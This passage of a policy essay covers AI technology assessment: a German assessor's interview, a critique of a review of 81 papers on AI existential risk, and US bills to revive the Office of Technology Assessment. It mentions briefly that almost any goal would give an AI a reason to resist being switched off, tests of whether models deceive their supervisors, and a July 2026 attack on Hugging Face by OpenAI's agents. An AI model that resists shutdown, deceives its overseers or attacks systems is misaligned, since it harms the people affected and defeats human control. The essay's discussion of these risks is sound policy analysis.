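Heil then asked whether thought experiments such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip machine had any basis in existing AI or were science fiction. Von Wendt compared the problem to hiring a builder. The customer has to explain exactly what they want, the builder may prefer to do less work for the money, and some faults appear only years later. He said all of this is harder with an AI, because people understand it less well than they understand builders and cannot take it to court. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off. He added that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did not yet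 pursue long-term plans of its own.

His proposed remedy would have suited a technology assessor, because it offered another way to serve the same purpose as general AI. He wanted developers to stop work on general AI until people understood how to control it, and to spend the money on specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thought such systems could solve nearly all the scientific and social problems for which people wanted general AI.

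Heil said that people in technology assessment avoid concrete statements about the more distant future, but he asked von Wendt for one anyway. Von Wendt feared that the critical period might begin before 2030.

Von Wendt also asked people to stop speculating about the motives of those who warn about AI and to address their arguments. Heil and his colleagues did not follow this advice in their review.

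### Eighty-one papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 journal papers from a search of the indexes Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024. The search returned papers that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and papers on "uncontrollable" or "rogue" AI.

They put three questions to these papers, and turned the answers into a checklist for readers of future ones.

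| Question | What they found | An item from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| How do the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk? | Many compare machines with people, and a considerable share assume that AI will become conscious or sentient | Does the paper slide from AI to general AI? |
| How do they treat time and probability? | Calculated dates and probabilities are very common, and some papers expect a sudden loss of control | Does the paper expect AI's abilities to grow steadily, exponentially or unpredictably? |
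| What do they say about the conditions AI depends on? | Almost nothing | Do the authors or their employers gain from drawing attention to AI? |

Some of the examples are easy to criticize. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality", and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. A few papers avoided the problem of defining AI by starting from what needs protection. Bajgar and Horenovsky, for instance, began with people's rights not to be killed, tortured or robbed, which either a robotic cleaner or a superintelligent machine could violate.

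Bareis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people build AI into society, including who owns it and what infrastructure it needs. Any future AI would have to develop out of those conditions. They would allow speculation, which they think can free people from habits of thought, but want it to start from firm premises. Their position is closer to that of Armin Grunwald, the head of ITAS, than to Nordmann's.

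They conclude, more harshly, that the futures in the papers are "wishful worries", or problems that it would be nice to have, rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize.

### What the search missed

Bareis and colleagues' conclusion that the danger is implausible goes further than their evidence. They show that many journal papers argue badly for the danger, but it may still be real. To support their conclusion, they would have had to test the best arguments for the danger, and most of those were not in the databases they searched.

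Bareis and colleagues chose journals because they expected indexing standards to ensure careful argument. This excluded the preprints, forums and company reports where safety researchers mostly publish. They acknowledge that the databases do not cover every scientific view, but they are referring to critics who publish elsewhere and do not discuss the same gap for AI safety. Their own project's paper on systemic risks came out as a preprint, so they would have had to exclude it too.

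The search terms probably affected the result too, because a researcher who tests whether a model deceives its supervisors may never write "human extinction". By contrast, Atoosa Kasirzadeh's broader review of safety research found mostly practical techniques and little about extinction.

Bareis and colleagues also mistakenly link the breakthrough at the board game Go with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, when the program was DeepMind's AlphaGo. The error doesn't affect their argument, but an AI researcher on the team would probably have caught it.

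One of the review's premises, that nobody can prove or disprove a future in which AI escapes control, no longer fully holds. It is still true of human extinction. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after the review came out, outside investigators could establish how many agents took part and what they seemed to be trying to do. Assessors can now study actual, limited losses of control as well as hypothetical total ones. The attack also supports the review's main recommendation, because any explanation of the attack has to cover how OpenAI had set up the computers the agents ran on.

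German assessors have treated loss of control both as a possible danger and as a story to interpret. Heil discussed the danger with von Wendt, and the planned survey would have gathered expert opinion on it, but the finished review mainly takes the second approach. The German parliamentary project on AI agents starts from products that people already use, so its researchers could address the question of control without having to defend a forecast.

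### What Congress has now

Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has had a science and technology team, which does part of the old Office of Technology Assessment's job. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that the team had published nearly 40 technology assessments by September 2025. The team also writes short explainers called Spotlights, and in November 2024 it began reporting on technologies that could affect Americans within ten years, which GAO plans to do annually.

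One of the Spotlights, a two-page document from September 2025, is about AI agents. It is long enough to tell a member of Congress what an agent is, but too short to assess whether a company could lose control of a large number of them.

GAO's team is also at risk. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a budget that would have cut GAO's funding by 49 per cent. Gene Dodaro, then its head, warned that he would have to reduce the staff by 63 per cent and curtail its investment in science and technology. GAO said it would keep the team whatever happened. But because the team is part of a larger agency, it can shrink without the vote in Congress that was needed to close the old office.

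The draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), from a congressional commission on biotechnology, would make the team a permanent part of GAO by law. The commission's draft *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a scientific adviser's office to direct questions from members of Congress to people who could answer them, and to do extra research where nobody could. The fact sheet for this bill invites members to sponsor it.

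### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 five members of the House introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act (H.R. 10946). Its lead sponsor, the California Democrat Mark Takano, said that "Congress cannot continue flying blind into the future" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster are also Democrats, while the fifth sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican. In June Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft law of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced AI models, so he has an immediate use for technical advice.

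According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the revived office would report on important trends in science and technology and would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research groups and companies for up to a year. It would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work.

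The bill does not set a budget for the office. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*, Takano (2024) had asked for $6 million to restart the old office, and Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for the same amount the next year. Adjusted for inflation, one of the old office's full assessments would cost about $1 million before overheads, so $6 million would pay for roughly six a year and nothing else. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that a real equivalent of the old office would need closer to $100 million.

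The bill has little chance of passing in this Congress, which had about two months left when Takano introduced it. The House subcommittee on modernization had held its last hearing of the session by August, according to Roll Call's *‘A forever project’* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Earlier attempts failed, and support was falling. Takano's first version, introduced in the 2019–2020 Congress, had 51 co-sponsors, all but one of them Democrats. The second had 31 and the third 11. The House once included $6 million in a draft budget, for 2020, but the Senate removed it. The new Congress may be more receptive, because Democrats won both houses in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. But Thom Tillis, the Republican who had sponsored the Senate version twice, had decided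 not to sponsor it again.

### Would members use it?

Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that passing the bill would be easier than getting members to use a new office. In her account, the old office closed because too few members used it. She applies a finding from science policy scholars that advice influences decisions only if people think it is credible, legitimate and relevant to what they have to decide. The old office took most of a decade to establish its credibility and legitimacy. In its early years, board members had their own aides working inside it, and the board's Republican vice chair quit. The office won trust after the board stopped choosing its staff and advisory panels, but in Goldman's view it never became relevant to enough members.

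The Federation supports the bill and keeps the old office's archive, so it is not neutral, but its diagnosis fits the office's history.

AI has created demand for advice. Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying their boss wants to "do something on AI" but has given them no further direction. Lobbyists are willing to provide advice. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $6 million on lobbying in 2025, as much as Takano wanted for the entire office, and Meta spent $26 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) cites both the year's attacks by AI agents and draft bills from AI companies as reasons for Congress to have its own experts.

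Takano's previous bill shows how a new office might meet this demand. The *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) would have let any member, not just a committee, request an assessment. Staff could have briefed members and helped them draft laws without asking the board. The board would also have had to report each year how many requests it received, which would have shown early whether anyone was using the office.

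Under one provision, the office was to carry out equal numbers of assessments for the two parties, as far as practicable, which could have caused trouble. If Republicans asked for three in a year and Democrats for thirty, the staff would have had to turn down most of the Democrats' requests or explain why equality was not practicable.

The two-week deadline could also lead the new office to duplicate the Congressional Research Service, which already gives members quick answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* replies that the office would offer long assessments as well as fast answers. But with $6 million, the office could easily let fast answers crowd out the long assessments, especially if members judged it by how quickly it replied.

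### Assessing a model from outside

An office like this could do a lot without working directly with AI models. It could compare two versions of a bill on AI testing, which the *International AI Safety Report* does not do, or work out who would bear the cost of a waiting period between models. Missile defence is an encouraging precedent, because Ashton Carter could assess weapons that had not been built by using facts that held for any design.

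There are few facts of that kind about AI models. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, and two models built in similar ways may differ greatly in how well they can break into a network. Two weeks would be enough to summarise other people's tests but not to run new ones. Transluce and Apollo Research allowed much longer for new tests at OpenAI.

Takano's 2023 bill would not have helped with this. It amended the 1972 Act but kept the ban on running laboratories and test facilities, and it added no right to examine a company's models. It also kept the board's power to issue subpoenas by majority vote. The board might have used a subpoena to get a company's internal test reports, but subpoenas are poorly suited to arranging weeks of experiments on the company's own computers.

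Borrowed staff would bring some of the missing knowledge. An engineer on leave from an AI company would know which tests to ask about and which answers to doubt. But the engineer would expect to return to the company within a year, and so might find some questions awkward to ask. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that Congress could attract people at the forefront of AI, though he thinks it could hire people who know far more than the average legislator. Britain attracted such people to its AI Security Institute by exempting it from the usual limits on civil service pay.

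Congress could also let its assessors use other testers' findings. For example, a law could give a congressional office the right to read, in confidence, the evidence METR saw inside Anthropic, so the office would not need its own laboratory. The office could then tell members whether the published conclusions followed from it, even if it could not show them the evidence.
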